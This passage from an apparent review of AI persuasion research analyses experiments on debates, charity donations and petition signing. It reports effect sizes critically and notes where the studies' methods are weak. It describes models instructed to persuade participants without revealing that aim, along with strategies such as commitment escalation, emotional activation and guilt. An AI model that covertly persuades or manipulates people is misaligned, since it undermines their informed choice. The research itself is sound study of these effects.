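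Other studies have similar findings. In the levers study, prompts that led a model to make more claims also tended to make it more persuasive. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 made more arguments than human persuaders and wrote eight sentences to their two. Stanford (2025) reports that readers who didn't know who had written a set of policy appeals credited the models' appeals for their logic and clear facts, and the human ones for their stories and personal experience.

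The R² of 0.89 describes group averages, so it doesn't mean that counting claims would predict 89% of the variation in how individuals respond. A high R² could also arise just because the AI versions made more claims and did better than the human groups. The fit was about as good within the human groups alone (0.89) and within the AI versions alone (0.90), which is some evidence against this explanation. But Studies 1 and 2 had only four human groups, and four unrelated points would fit that closely by chance about 6% of the time.

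The bigger difficulty is identifying which feature of the AI's replies changed people's opinions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a normal or a limited AI, so they could show that the limits reduced its persuasiveness. But the limits changed the length, speed and number of claims together. When the researchers included the number of claims and the number of words in the same analysis, claims had the stronger association with opinion change. This favours the explanation that the number of claims matters, but it doesn't rule out some other quality of long, rapid replies.

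The published figures allow a rough check. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to about 4.6. AI at full speed made 37, and in Study 1 it was 6.0 pp more persuasive than the debaters. Going from 3 claims to 37 is about 3.6 doublings, which gives roughly 1.7 pp per doubling. If only the number of claims mattered, the other differences should follow from it:

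| Comparison | Claims per conversation | Expected difference (pp) | Measured difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before and after coaching | 3 and 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coached debaters and limited AI | 4.6 and 12 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Limited AI and full-speed AI | 12 and 37 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The coaching result fits this explanation well, since the debaters added only a couple of claims and a large improvement was therefore unlikely. The limited AI, however, did worse than expected for its 12 claims. Perhaps waiting a minute and a half for each short message made it less persuasive, or perhaps a debater's claim is more persuasive than a model's. Either way, the number of claims seems to explain much of the difference in persuasiveness, but not all of it.

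It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim could add a little, a longer list could be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person, or people could take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. An experiment that varied the number of claims while holding length and speed constant would directly test whether the number affects persuasion. Varying whether the extra claims were relevant would help separate the three explanations.

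The quiz study had suggested instead that Claude persuaded people partly through words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". The expert comparison did not support this, since AI used fewer such words than people did and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead.

### Arguing back

A conversation also depends on how the person being persuaded behaves, and people may behave differently towards a machine. In *From People to Prompts*, the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino (2026) describes experiments he ran with S. Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view.

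People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones. Tomaino argues that people see little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind, and that people who don't defend a view are more likely to give it up.

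Because the researchers decided what to tell each participant, the experiments show that the belief itself matters. Salvi and colleagues' debates could not show this. As FBK Magazine notes, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, but they may have decided it was an AI because it had changed their mind. The role of arguing back is less certain even in Tomaino's experiments, because participants chose how much to argue. Opinions about when to exercise are also easier to give up than most political opinions.

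Other results suggest that the effect depends on what people believe about the AI. Stanford describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages opposing their views when the messages supposedly came from AI, which they considered better informed and less biased than a person. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that short messages suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against people's party reduced its effect on their beliefs by 28%. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate were more critical of the arguments.

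The limits on the AI in Study 2 also raised ratings of its human-likeness by 7.5 points out of 100. If people argue back more when they think they are talking to a person, that could explain part of the 4.2 pp drop that the claim-density account attributes to the missing claims. Telling all participants the truth about their partner would remove the uncertainty about what they believed, but also change what the experiment measures.

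### Why earlier studies found parity

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models directly with people, covering 17,422 participants and 12 estimates of the difference. On average, models and people were almost equally persuasive, with models ahead by 0.02 SD and an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions in the expert comparison had an SD of 30 points, AI's lead over random laypeople there would be about 0.27 SD, well above that interval.

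The two results are compatible because they concern different models and tasks. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two of the 12 estimates measured only perceived persuasiveness, which may be a poor measure of opinions. The estimates behind the average also differ a lot, since about three quarters of the variation between them appears to reflect real differences between the studies rather than chance.

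Format may be one of those differences. Seven of the estimates came from single written messages, which give a model little opportunity to write more than a person. Anthropic asked both people and models to write 250 words and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. Coached debaters also tied with the AI when it was limited to human length.

The meta-analysis provides only weak support for this idea. When format was analysed alone, conversations favoured models over people by 0.05 SD more than single messages did, which was not significant. An analysis that also accounted for the model and the topic put this difference at 0.49 SD, but it fitted five such factors to only 12 estimates. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which strongly suggests that it was fitting noise. Five of the seven single-message estimates used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so these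 studies can't separate the effect of format from that of using an old model. Comparing one current model with the same people in both formats would isolate the effect of format.

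## Measuring donations

Because donating costs people money, a donation is harder to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers than a changed answer on a questionnaire. A charity can also compare donations directly with the cost of the appeal. However, donations depend heavily on things other than the message, such as how generous people are and whether they already care about the cause, so experiments need many participants to detect the effect of an appeal.

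Some studies use pretend money, such as the €10 in the charity chatbot experiments by Genç and colleagues. This lets researchers offer larger sums. Other studies promise participants a real bonus and let them give some of it away. People probably give away a windfall more easily than their savings, so some studies deduct donations from participants' pay instead, though this is still money they didn't have before the study began.

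The number of charities also affects what a donation experiment can measure. With one charity, people choose between giving money and keeping it, so the experiment can show whether an appeal raises more money. With several charities sharing a budget, this is harder to tell, because an appeal may only shift money between them. Suppose someone always gives 10 cents and would normally split it equally between two charities. A better appeal for one of them might change the split to 6 and 4 cents. That charity would then receive 20% more, but the total donated would stay the same.

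Any fixed bonus also limits how much a participant can donate. If the bonus is £1, someone who would have given £5 in response to one appeal and £20 in response to another gives £1 in both cases, so the experiment records no difference between the appeals.

### Givers and gifts

An average gift combines two quantities:

average gift = share of people who give × average gift among givers

Suppose a charity tests three appeals, each on 100 people with a £1 bonus.

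| Appeal | Share who give | Average among givers | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40% | 50p | 20p |
| "Any amount helps" | 60% | 40p | 24p |
| "£1 buys a week of school meals" | 40% | 60p | 24p |

The second and third appeals both raise 4p more per person than the plain request, but the second increases the number of donors, while the third increases the average gift from the same number of donors. A charity that plans to write to its donors again might prefer the second. Economists call the share of people who give the extensive margin and the average gift among those who give the intensive margin.

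"Any amount helps" could have lowered the average among givers without making anyone give less. The same 40 people might have given 50p each and another 20 people 20p each, which makes £24 from 60 people, or 40p each. Randomization makes the whole groups comparable, but not the givers within them, because the appeal affects who gives. The average across everyone, including people who gave nothing, is therefore the safest measure of an appeal's effect.

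### Persuasion for Good

One of the early datasets in this field, from *Persuasion for Good* (2019), contains only conversations between people. Wang, Shi and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly chose one person in each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on strategy, and each person had to take at least ten turns. Afterwards, both privately entered the amount they wanted to give. In the 1,017 conversations, 54% of persuadees gave something, and the average gift was $0.35.

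Counting promises instead of the amounts persuadees entered privately would have greatly overstated the persuaders' success. In 300 conversations that the researchers studied closely, 236 persuadees agreed to donate, but 88 of them then gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised. (Wang and colleagues put the share who gave nothing at 43%, although 88 out of 236 is 37%.)

The conversations also had no control group, so the 54% doesn't show how much the persuaders achieved.

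The researchers labelled each sentence in the 300 conversations with one of ten strategies or as no strategy. Seven were appeals: using logic, evoking emotion, citing the charity's credibility, making a small first request that leads to a larger one, pointing to the persuader's own example, telling personal stories, and giving practical information about how to donate. The other three were questions about the charity, the persuadee's views on the task, and the persuadee's own life.

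Of the ten strategies, only providing practical information had a significant positive association with donating. But Wang and colleagues point out that people who have already decided to donate are more likely to ask how the donation works, so the information may not have caused the donations. The result could also be due to chance. If none of the strategies had any effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

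Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, analysed far more data from the same conversations. Three language models labelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns, using 41 strategies in 11 categories, and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa from 0.38 to 0.54). The categories a persuader used explained very little about whether the persuadee donated, with a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) of about 0.015.

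Guilt stood out among the strategies because 32.7% of persuadees gave when the persuader tried to make them feel guilty, compared with 56.0% in the other conversations. The gap was about 23 pp whichever model did the labelling. Petrova and colleagues suggest that guilt may backfire because people resist when they feel someone is limiting their freedom to choose.

The timing suggests another explanation:

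| When guilt first appeared | Conversations | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |

This would happen if persuaders turned to guilt after everything else had failed, because someone who still needs persuading at the end of a conversation is unlikely to give whatever the persuader tries. This is less of a problem for guilt used early, but there were only 37 such conversations. The share of people who donated in them has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so it could easily be the same as the share without guilt. After adjusting for how positive and interested the persuadee sounded, the odds of a donation were still 40% lower with guilt. This is some evidence that guilt itself reduces donations, though a model's labels for tone will miss some of a person's reluctance.

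Reciprocity, such as offering to match a donation, was the strategy most consistently associated with more giving. People donated in 72.2% of conversations where the persuader used it, compared with 52.2% where the persuader did not. But the example that Petrova and colleagues quote begins "That's great! Every bit helps", which sounds like a reply to someone who has just agreed to give, so the strategy may sometimes have followed the decision to donate. To show that any of these strategies caused the gifts, researchers would need to assign them to persuaders at random.

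The recorded amounts are also doubtful. Petrova and colleagues report an average gift of $2.17, which is consistent with 53.6% of people giving an average of $4.05 each, but is six times the $0.35 reported in 2019 for the same conversations. Nobody could give more than their pay for the task, and the published example conversation treats $0.30 as a full donation, so an average of $4.05 among givers is hard to believe. Perhaps a few people typed "50" when they meant 50 cents. Results about whether people gave don't depend on these amounts, so they are more trustworthy than results about how much people gave.

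### Predicting gifts from the conversation

If strategies mattered a great deal, a program should be able to predict a donation from the transcript. Attempts so far have had little success, although some are weaker evidence than they appear.

Chen, Ghosal and colleagues (2020), in *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding*, mainly tried to recognize the persuaders' strategies. The "negative results" in their subtitle are about recognition, where their new design did no better than older ones. They also trained the model to predict whether the persuasion succeeded, but this was a side task and they don't report its accuracy. They mention that the model had trouble with people who refused at first and agreed later. Those conversations are arguably the most interesting in the dataset, because somebody visibly changed their mind.

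*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* reports an attempt to predict the amount donated from the persuader's turns alone. The researchers measured the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. When they asked models for a forecast, the error was $152, or $102 with a refined prompt. A small network trained on the models' strategy scores reduced it to $4.63.

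These errors are very large for gifts that averaged $0.35, but squaring gives a few bad forecasts great weight. In a test of 153 conversations, a single forecast that missed by about $1,900 could produce an error of $152 even if all the others were perfect. The $4.63 error is just as odd. If no gift could exceed $2, for instance, always guessing $1 would never miss by more than $1. Most likely, the data contain the same implausibly large amounts that raised the average in the 2026 analysis, so the errors are a poor measure of how predictable gifts are.

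Predicting whether people gave avoids this problem. The statistical model of Petrova and colleagues, using only strategy categories, ranked a successful conversation above an unsuccessful one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used guilt, reciprocity and the persuadee's tone and interest reached 67%. Some of that improvement comes from the persuadee's reactions, which often reveal the decision. Tone was a much better predictor of whether people gave than of how much, and among givers its correlation with the amount was only 0.03.

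### Early tests of bot identity

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, used the 2019 conversations to build a chatbot that followed a fixed agenda and reused sentences written by human persuaders. They randomly assigned 790 people to versions of the chatbot that were labelled either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)" and that opened with different kinds of questions or with none. Participants could give any part of their $2 pay to Save the Children, and 45% gave something. With human persuaders, 54% had donated, but the two groups took part at different times and under different conditions, so the difference doesn't measure how much less persuasive the chatbot was.

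The label had little effect on whether people thought they were talking to a person. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" at the start of every message, 36.1% thought they were, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". Neither the label nor the opening questions had a clear overall effect on donations.

People who thought Jessie was human had about 1.55 times the odds of donating. Shi and colleagues conclude that perceived identity affects donations but the displayed identity doesn't. But the researchers randomly assigned only the labels, so people's decisions about donating may have influenced what they believed. If someone refused, the bot moved on to its next appeal, and one participant took Jessie for a bot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". People who agreed quickly saw fewer of these appeals.

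The study also reports that the "(bot)" label reduced giving among participants who believed the label they saw. Limiting the analysis to these participants left only people who thought Jessie was a bot in the "(bot)" group and only people who thought Jessie was a person in the other. The result is therefore the earlier comparison between people with different beliefs, not an experimental one, and it has the same weakness.

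In this reduced group, the correlation between giving and ratings of Jessie's persuasiveness was only 0.15, which was not significant after correction for the number of correlations tested.

### Six appeals and ten cents

Caffier and colleagues tested short written appeals instead of conversations. In each of two experiments, American participants saw six Twitter-style posts on one page, each asking for money for a different cancer research charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three, all within 280 characters. Participants did not know who had written which. They could divide a $0.10 bonus however they liked between themselves and the six charities.

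| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 658 | 642 |
| Human writers | 16 people with academic training in behavioural science | 164 members of the public |
| Share of participants who gave anything | 89.8% | 77.3% |
| Share of bonus per model-written post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share of bonus per human-written post | 12.7% | 10.5% |

Both differences are statistically significant but tiny in absolute terms, at 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post. The model's posts raised 12% more than the human ones in the first experiment and 27% more in the second. Among people who donated, the model's posts received 52.7% and 55.3% of the money.

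With three posts of each kind, participants in the first experiment gave away about 81% of the bonus, or 8.1 cents. Since 89.8% of them gave something, givers donated about 9 of their 10 cents on average. In the second experiment, givers donated about 9.2 cents (7.1 / 0.773). Because givers kept so little, the posts mainly affected how they divided the money. The experiments show that a model's appeal can attract a slightly larger share of donations when it competes with human ones, but not that charities would raise more in total if they all used a model.

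Each participant saw posts from each source in three versions. One was aimed at no particular audience, one at people of the participant's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one at somebody different. For instance, a religious, right-leaning older man might see a post aimed at a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

In the first experiment, accurately personalised posts did better than mismatched ones but no better than generic ones. In the second, accurately personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. This would explain a gain for the human posts, but the model-written posts were the same as in the first experiment, and there was no sign that personalisation helped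 them less. The different results may be due more to the participants, or to chance, than to the writers.

One might expect the model's wording to make its posts less effective than people's. They were about 1.6 SD harder to read by a standard formula, used longer words and scored lower on LIWC's measure of authenticity. They also had a more varied vocabulary. Length can't explain their success, since the human posts were longer than the model's in the first experiment (38.7 words against 36.0) and shorter in the second (30.0 words). Nobody varied these features one at a time, so their individual effects are unknown. The 280-character limit also kept the model from overwhelming readers with information. Its lead was small under that limit, which fits the suggestion that much of a model's advantage in conversation comes from writing more.

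Ratings of perceived persuasiveness correlated with gifts at 0.34 and 0.38. Squaring these correlations suggests that the ratings account for about 12% and 14% of the variation in gifts. Likes were slightly less correlated with gifts, at 0.26 and 0.31.

Part of each correlation may come from people who rate every post highly and also give more. That part of the correlation doesn't help a charity choose between appeals. There is some evidence of this in the first experiment, where more religious participants found the posts more persuasive and gave more. Adjusting for religiosity would only reduce the correlation from 0.34 to about 0.30. People who already knew a charity also rated its post higher and gave it more, which reflects the charity's reputation more than the quality of the post.

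Comparing versions of the posts is more informative, and here the ratings only partly matched the donations. The model's posts received higher ratings and more money than the human ones in both experiments. In the second experiment, personalised posts received more money overall than generic ones, but their ratings did not differ significantly, whether the posts were written by the model (4.93 for personalised and 4.94 for generic, out of 7) or by humans, so a charity that relied on ratings would have concluded that personalisation wasn't worthwhile.

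### A model against professional canvassers

The £1 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the fourth study in their comparison of AI with experts, used a single charity and a control group, so it could measure whether persuasion raised the total donated. The human competition was also much stronger. The 18 canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Of the 2,888 potential donors, 1,528 talked with the model, 1,019 with a canvasser and 341 with an AI about an unrelated topic.

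| Comparison | Outcome | Difference (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and control | Share of the bonus given | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers and control | Share of the bonus given | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI and canvassers | Share of the bonus given | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |
| AI and canvassers | Share of people who gave | 6.0 | 2.6 to 9.5 |
| AI and canvassers | Share of the bonus given, among givers | 12.9 | 10.0 to 15.8 |

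The study describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers (21.3 / 6.6 ≈ 3.2). That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' own effect could be from about 1.5 to 11.6 points. The AI's 14.7-point lead is clear and is a better summary. Dropout is unlikely to explain the lead, since it was only 3.5% and did not differ detectably between the groups.

The AI did better on both the share of people who gave and the size of their gifts, but most of its lead came from larger gifts. An extra 6.0% of people gave something, and none of them could give more than the whole bonus, so they can account for at most 6.0 of the 14.7 points. At least 8.7 points must therefore come from higher average gifts. This split is approximate because the published estimates adjust for people's earlier attitudes and other characteristics. If the extra givers were reluctant and gave only a few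 pence, they would have lowered the AI's average among givers, and its effect on the other givers would be larger than 12.9 points.

The model was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to use a strategy the researchers call impact-efficacy, which means giving concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. This strategy had already done well at moving people to act in the petition experiments. The researchers didn't test the model without these instructions, so the result doesn't separate the model's skill from the strength of the strategy. Canvassers given the same evidence about what works might have raised more.

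The ratings donors gave their partners don't show what produced the gifts either. Donors answered 14 questions about seven ways a fundraiser might encourage giving, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its lead was 10.3 points out of 100 for impact-efficacy, the strategy in its instructions, but 15.0 for helping people plan how they would act and 12.6 for building up commitment step by step. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who felt convinced may have given their partner high marks for everything. Donors also rated the AI as more empathetic, but this is weak evidence that empathy produced the gifts, because the AI scored better on nearly everything.

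The canvassers are a more demanding comparison than the writers in the two ten-cent experiments. Those writers didn't have to be professional fundraisers, and the 164 from the public had little to gain, since ten of them would win $10, an average of about 61 cents each. The canvassers were experienced and well paid, and had raised money for the same charity. But there were only 18 of them, all from one firm, and they usually talk to donors in person. People who write appeals for a living might do better in text.

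The stakes were much lower than in the canvassers' normal work. Their firm had raised about £36.50 per donor for Save the Children, while participants in the study could give at most £1, from a bonus they had just received. A few good reasons may persuade someone to give up a small bonus but not to donate money they already had. The effect also appears to have been short-lived, since neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation decision about four and a half months later.

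The text-only setting probably favoured the AI. The canvassers had to type every message, so they couldn't use tone of voice or eye contact as they could at the door, and many people find it harder to refuse someone standing in front of them. The donation study didn't include an AI restricted to human speed and length, so nobody knows whether those limits would have eliminated the AI's lead in raising money, as they did its lead over coached debaters.

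## Whether a change of opinion predicts action

Most experiments on persuasion by AI measure only opinions, which are easier to measure than behaviour. This is reasonable if the approaches that change opinions most also get the most people to act. The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by measuring both opinions and behaviour in the same people.

### The petition experiments

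The researchers ran one experiment in September 2025 and another in March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults in all, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions from campaign groups, with demands such as proportional representation, better treatment of mother pigs and the right to work for people seeking asylum. Six of the petitions appeared in both.

About a fifth of participants chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The others each discussed one of the petitions with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The model was told to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

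Participants who wanted to sign could then do so on a separate website, where they also had to agree to receive emails from the organisation. They could give up at any point, and only completed signatures counted. The names and email addresses went to the real petition and the researchers didn't store them, so they presumably couldn't check for false names.

| Outcome | Effect in 2025 | Effect in 2026 |
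|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Kept charity money with the petition's organisation | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | Not measured |
| Clicks in a fundraising task | +2.3 | Not measured |

In 2025, participants had a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4, chosen at random. Those who had talked about the petition gave its organisation 8p more on average, or 12p more if their bonus was £2 or £4. In the fundraising task, participants could click up to 100 times to raise 3p per click, so 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7p. The increase in clicks was no longer significant when the petition about child poverty was excluded.

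The figures for charity money come from slightly different choices. In 2025, participants could switch the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In 2026, they could give 25p to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

The models' main task was to get signatures, so these gifts were largely a by-product. The 4.9 pp is therefore not comparable with the 21.3 pp in the £1 experiment, where the model asked for a donation.

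The larger effect on signing in 2026 could be due to newer models, different petitions or better instructions. Better instructions can't fully explain it, because the effect of a prompt used in both experiments also rose, from about 12 to 16 percentage points.

Faisal (2026) reports in a news article, *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, that a conversation raised the share of people who signed from about 21% to about 40%, which matches the 2026 effect of 19.7 pp. When 21% of people sign, the SD is about 41 pp, so that rise is 0.48 SD. Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD in the same experiment. Part of the difference may be due to the questions, because people had already rated their support and may have wanted to stay consistent, but had not yet been asked to sign.

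### Eight strategies

In 2026, the researchers gave the models eight sets of instructions and tested each on about 1,000 people.

| Strategy | What the model did | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Sought a series of increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
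| Emotional activation | Used vivid images and injustice to arouse empathy and outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Described the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Had the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Gave evidence of what individual actions achieve | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Gave facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

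The overall effect of 19.7 pp implies that the four strategies in the middle averaged about 19.0.

For the petition about pigs, issue information might include the number of sows kept in crates, and impact information might describe an earlier petition that changed a farming rule. A model using implementation intentions might suggest that the user open the petition page as soon as the chat ends.

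The strategies differed in effectiveness (p = 0.002), but their exact order is uncertain. With 1,000 people per strategy, the difference between any two has a margin of error of about 4 pp. The combined strategy was clearly better than issue information, by 7.5 pp, but its 2.5 pp lead over implementation intentions could easily be due to chance.

After the conversation, participants rated how strongly it had produced each strategy's intended effect, such as outrage or a definite plan. Each single strategy generally scored highest on its own intended effect, and the combined strategy scored high on nearly all of them. Judging by these ratings, the models seem to have followed their instructions.

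### How much the correlations can show

Hackenburg and colleagues compared effects on opinion and action by treating each version of the AI as one data point. The 2025 experiment had 15 versions (five models, each with three types of prompt), and the 2026 experiment had eight, one for each strategy. If people sign the petition because the AI changed their opinion, versions with a larger effect on support for it should usually have a larger effect on signing too.

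The correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.05 in 2025 and 0.18 in 2026, and neither was significant. How much participants said they had learned was closely related to the effect on opinion (0.87 in 2025 and 0.85 in 2026) but not to the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

Correlations from so few points are very imprecise. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval by first converting the correlation r to

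z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. In 2025, z is 0.05 and the margin is 1.96/√12, or 0.57, so z could be anywhere from −0.52 to 0.62. Converting those limits back gives an interval for r from −0.47 to 0.55.

| Effects compared | Points | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion and signing, 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Opinion and signing, 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
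| Learning and opinion, 2025 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| Learning and signing, 2025 | 15 | −0.15 | −0.62 to 0.39 |

Pooling the two experiments gives a correlation of about 0.09 between opinion change and signing, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. The data are therefore compatible with a true correlation of 0.5, which would make opinion change a useful guide to action. At that correlation, the 2025 experiment would have had about a 48% chance of finding a significant result, and the 2026 experiment about 23%. To have an 80% chance, an experiment would need to test about 29 versions of the AI, even if it measured each version's effects without error.

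A correlation also requires both effects to vary across strategies. If every strategy raised signing by 20 percentage points, the effect on signing couldn't correlate with the effect on opinion, even if changes of opinion had produced many of the signatures. In 2026, the strategies all had fairly similar effects on signing, while their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD.

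Some of the variation in signing between the strategies was also due to chance. The statistic for differences between the strategies was 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7, so about 69% of the variation was real ((22.4 − 7)/22.4). The chance variation would shrink a true correlation by only about a sixth (√0.69 ≈ 0.83). Chance probably had a larger effect in 2025, when each version of the AI talked with only about 430 people. With so few people, each estimate would typically be off by about 2 pp, while the average effects on signing of the issue-information and randomly chosen prompts differed by only about 1 pp.

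The study's abstract accurately reports "no evidence of a correlation", but a heading in the results describes the two kinds of change as uncorrelated, which these data can't establish.

### Signatures without a change of opinion

The individual strategies give better evidence of a gap between opinion and action. All eight raised signing by at least 16.2 percentage points, but some had no significant effect on support for the petition. A study that measured only opinions would have concluded that those strategies did little or nothing.

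Issue information, by contrast, did better than other prompts at changing opinions but not at getting signatures. In 2025, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 pp). In 2026, it was again among the best strategies for changing opinions but came last for signing, about 4 pp below the average of the other seven. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 3 pp, so issue information was probably worse at getting signatures, but perhaps only slightly. The other strategies in 2026 were designed to get people to act, which may be why issue information fell behind them but not behind the random prompts in 2025.

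This result concerns facts about the issue and may not apply to other facts. Impact information is also factual, and Hackenburg and colleagues later chose it for their £1 donation experiment. Impact information may have had a larger effect on signing than issue information, but the difference was at most 4.4 percentage points, about equal to the margin of error.

Opinions and signing also changed mainly in different people. Most of the increase in signing came from prior supporters, defined as participants who had rated their agreement with the petition at 6 or 7 out of 7, while opinions moved mostly among everyone else.

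The researchers found that the opinion result wasn't just due to the fact that someone who starts at 7 can't go any higher. The comparison was exploratory, though, so it deserves less weight than the planned test of issue information.

### Persuasion and mobilization

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing someone's mind, from mobilization, which means getting people to act on a view they already hold. Different messages can be effective for each.

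Suppose two people are asked to sign a petition to protect a local wood. Ann opposes it and rates her support at 2 out of 7. Ben rates his at 6 but has never got round to signing. Reading facts about the wood raises Ann's rating to 4, which isn't enough to make her sign, and Ben already knows them. A message that helps people plan when to sign has no effect on Ann, but Ben signs that evening. In a town made up equally of Anns and Bens, the facts would raise average support from 4 to 5 without adding any signatures, while the planning message would lead half the town to sign.

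| Message | Average change in support | Share who sign |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the wood | +1 point | 0% |
| Help with a plan | 0 points | 50% |

Only people who support the petition sign it, so a person's opinion is good evidence of whether they might sign. A researcher comparing the two messages would miss this and conclude that changing opinions is unrelated to getting signatures.

The petition results can be consistent with older research in which attitudes predict behaviour fairly well, because that research compared people with one another, while the petition study compared versions of an AI. *The persuasive impact of attitudinal, behavioral, and combined message statements* (Zhou and Albarracín, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which people's attitudes towards a behaviour correlated at between 0.49 and 0.62 with their intentions and behaviour.

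People's attitudes towards doing something can differ from their attitudes towards the thing itself. Someone may want better lives for pigs and still consider petitions a waste of time. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they supported the petition and the organisation behind it. Answers about whether signing was worthwhile might have corresponded more closely to who signed.

A favourable attitude towards an action is only one influence on whether people intend to do it. Fishbein and Cappella (2006) describe two others, perceived norms (what people think others do and expect of them) and self-efficacy (their confidence that they can do it). The importance of each depends on the behaviour. In research they cite, the intention to have a colonoscopy depended almost entirely on norms, while attitudes and self-efficacy influenced the intention to exercise. Convincing people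 of the medical benefits of a colonoscopy might therefore improve their attitude without making them much more likely to book one.

People also fail to do things they intend to do, like the persuadees in *Persuasion for Good* who broke their promises to donate. Implementation intentions, which are plans for when, where and how to act, are meant to help people follow through, and they can do so without changing anyone's opinion of the cause.

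*Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025) generalises this, proposing that a strategy aimed at beliefs, attitudes or behaviour affects its own target most. The effects in its diagram are hypothetical, so the proposal is a theory to test rather than evidence. The results for issue information fit the theory well.

Other evidence suggests that opinions predict action better than the petition study implies. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* covers 22 kinds of variation between messages and reports that attitudes, and especially intentions, were good predictors of which message would change behaviour more. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this paper among others to support their statement that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond, although the paper's main finding is that they usually do.

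An experiment by Zhou and Albarracín had a similar result for intentions. They showed 300 people positive or negative social media posts about products such as cars and mugs, and measured attitudes and intentions to buy on 5-point scales. For posts like "The car was good, and I bought it", the positive and negative versions differed by 2.16 points in their effect on attitudes and 1.73 in their effect on intentions. For posts like "I bought the car", the differences were 0.92 and 0.50. Across all six types of post, the published effects on attitudes and intentions correlate at 0.96.

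That correlation was much more likely to be high than the ones in the petition study. The largest effect on intentions was more than three times the smallest, so there was plenty of variation to explain. The intentions were also only answers on the same questionnaire, about products that participants had no opportunity to buy.

How well a change of opinion predicts action may also depend on the type of persuasion. A post or an essay mostly gives people reasons, so its effect on behaviour probably depends a good deal on whether they accept them. A chatbot can also ask for a commitment, help with a plan and urge someone to act straight away, all of which could lead to a signature from someone whose opinion hasn't changed. Measuring opinion change may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between arguments, but a poor way to compare an argument with a request for commitment.

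## Whether study results carry over to ordinary life

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it with a model for several minutes. The objection that the results won't carry over to ordinary life has four premises, and the evidence bears on each differently.

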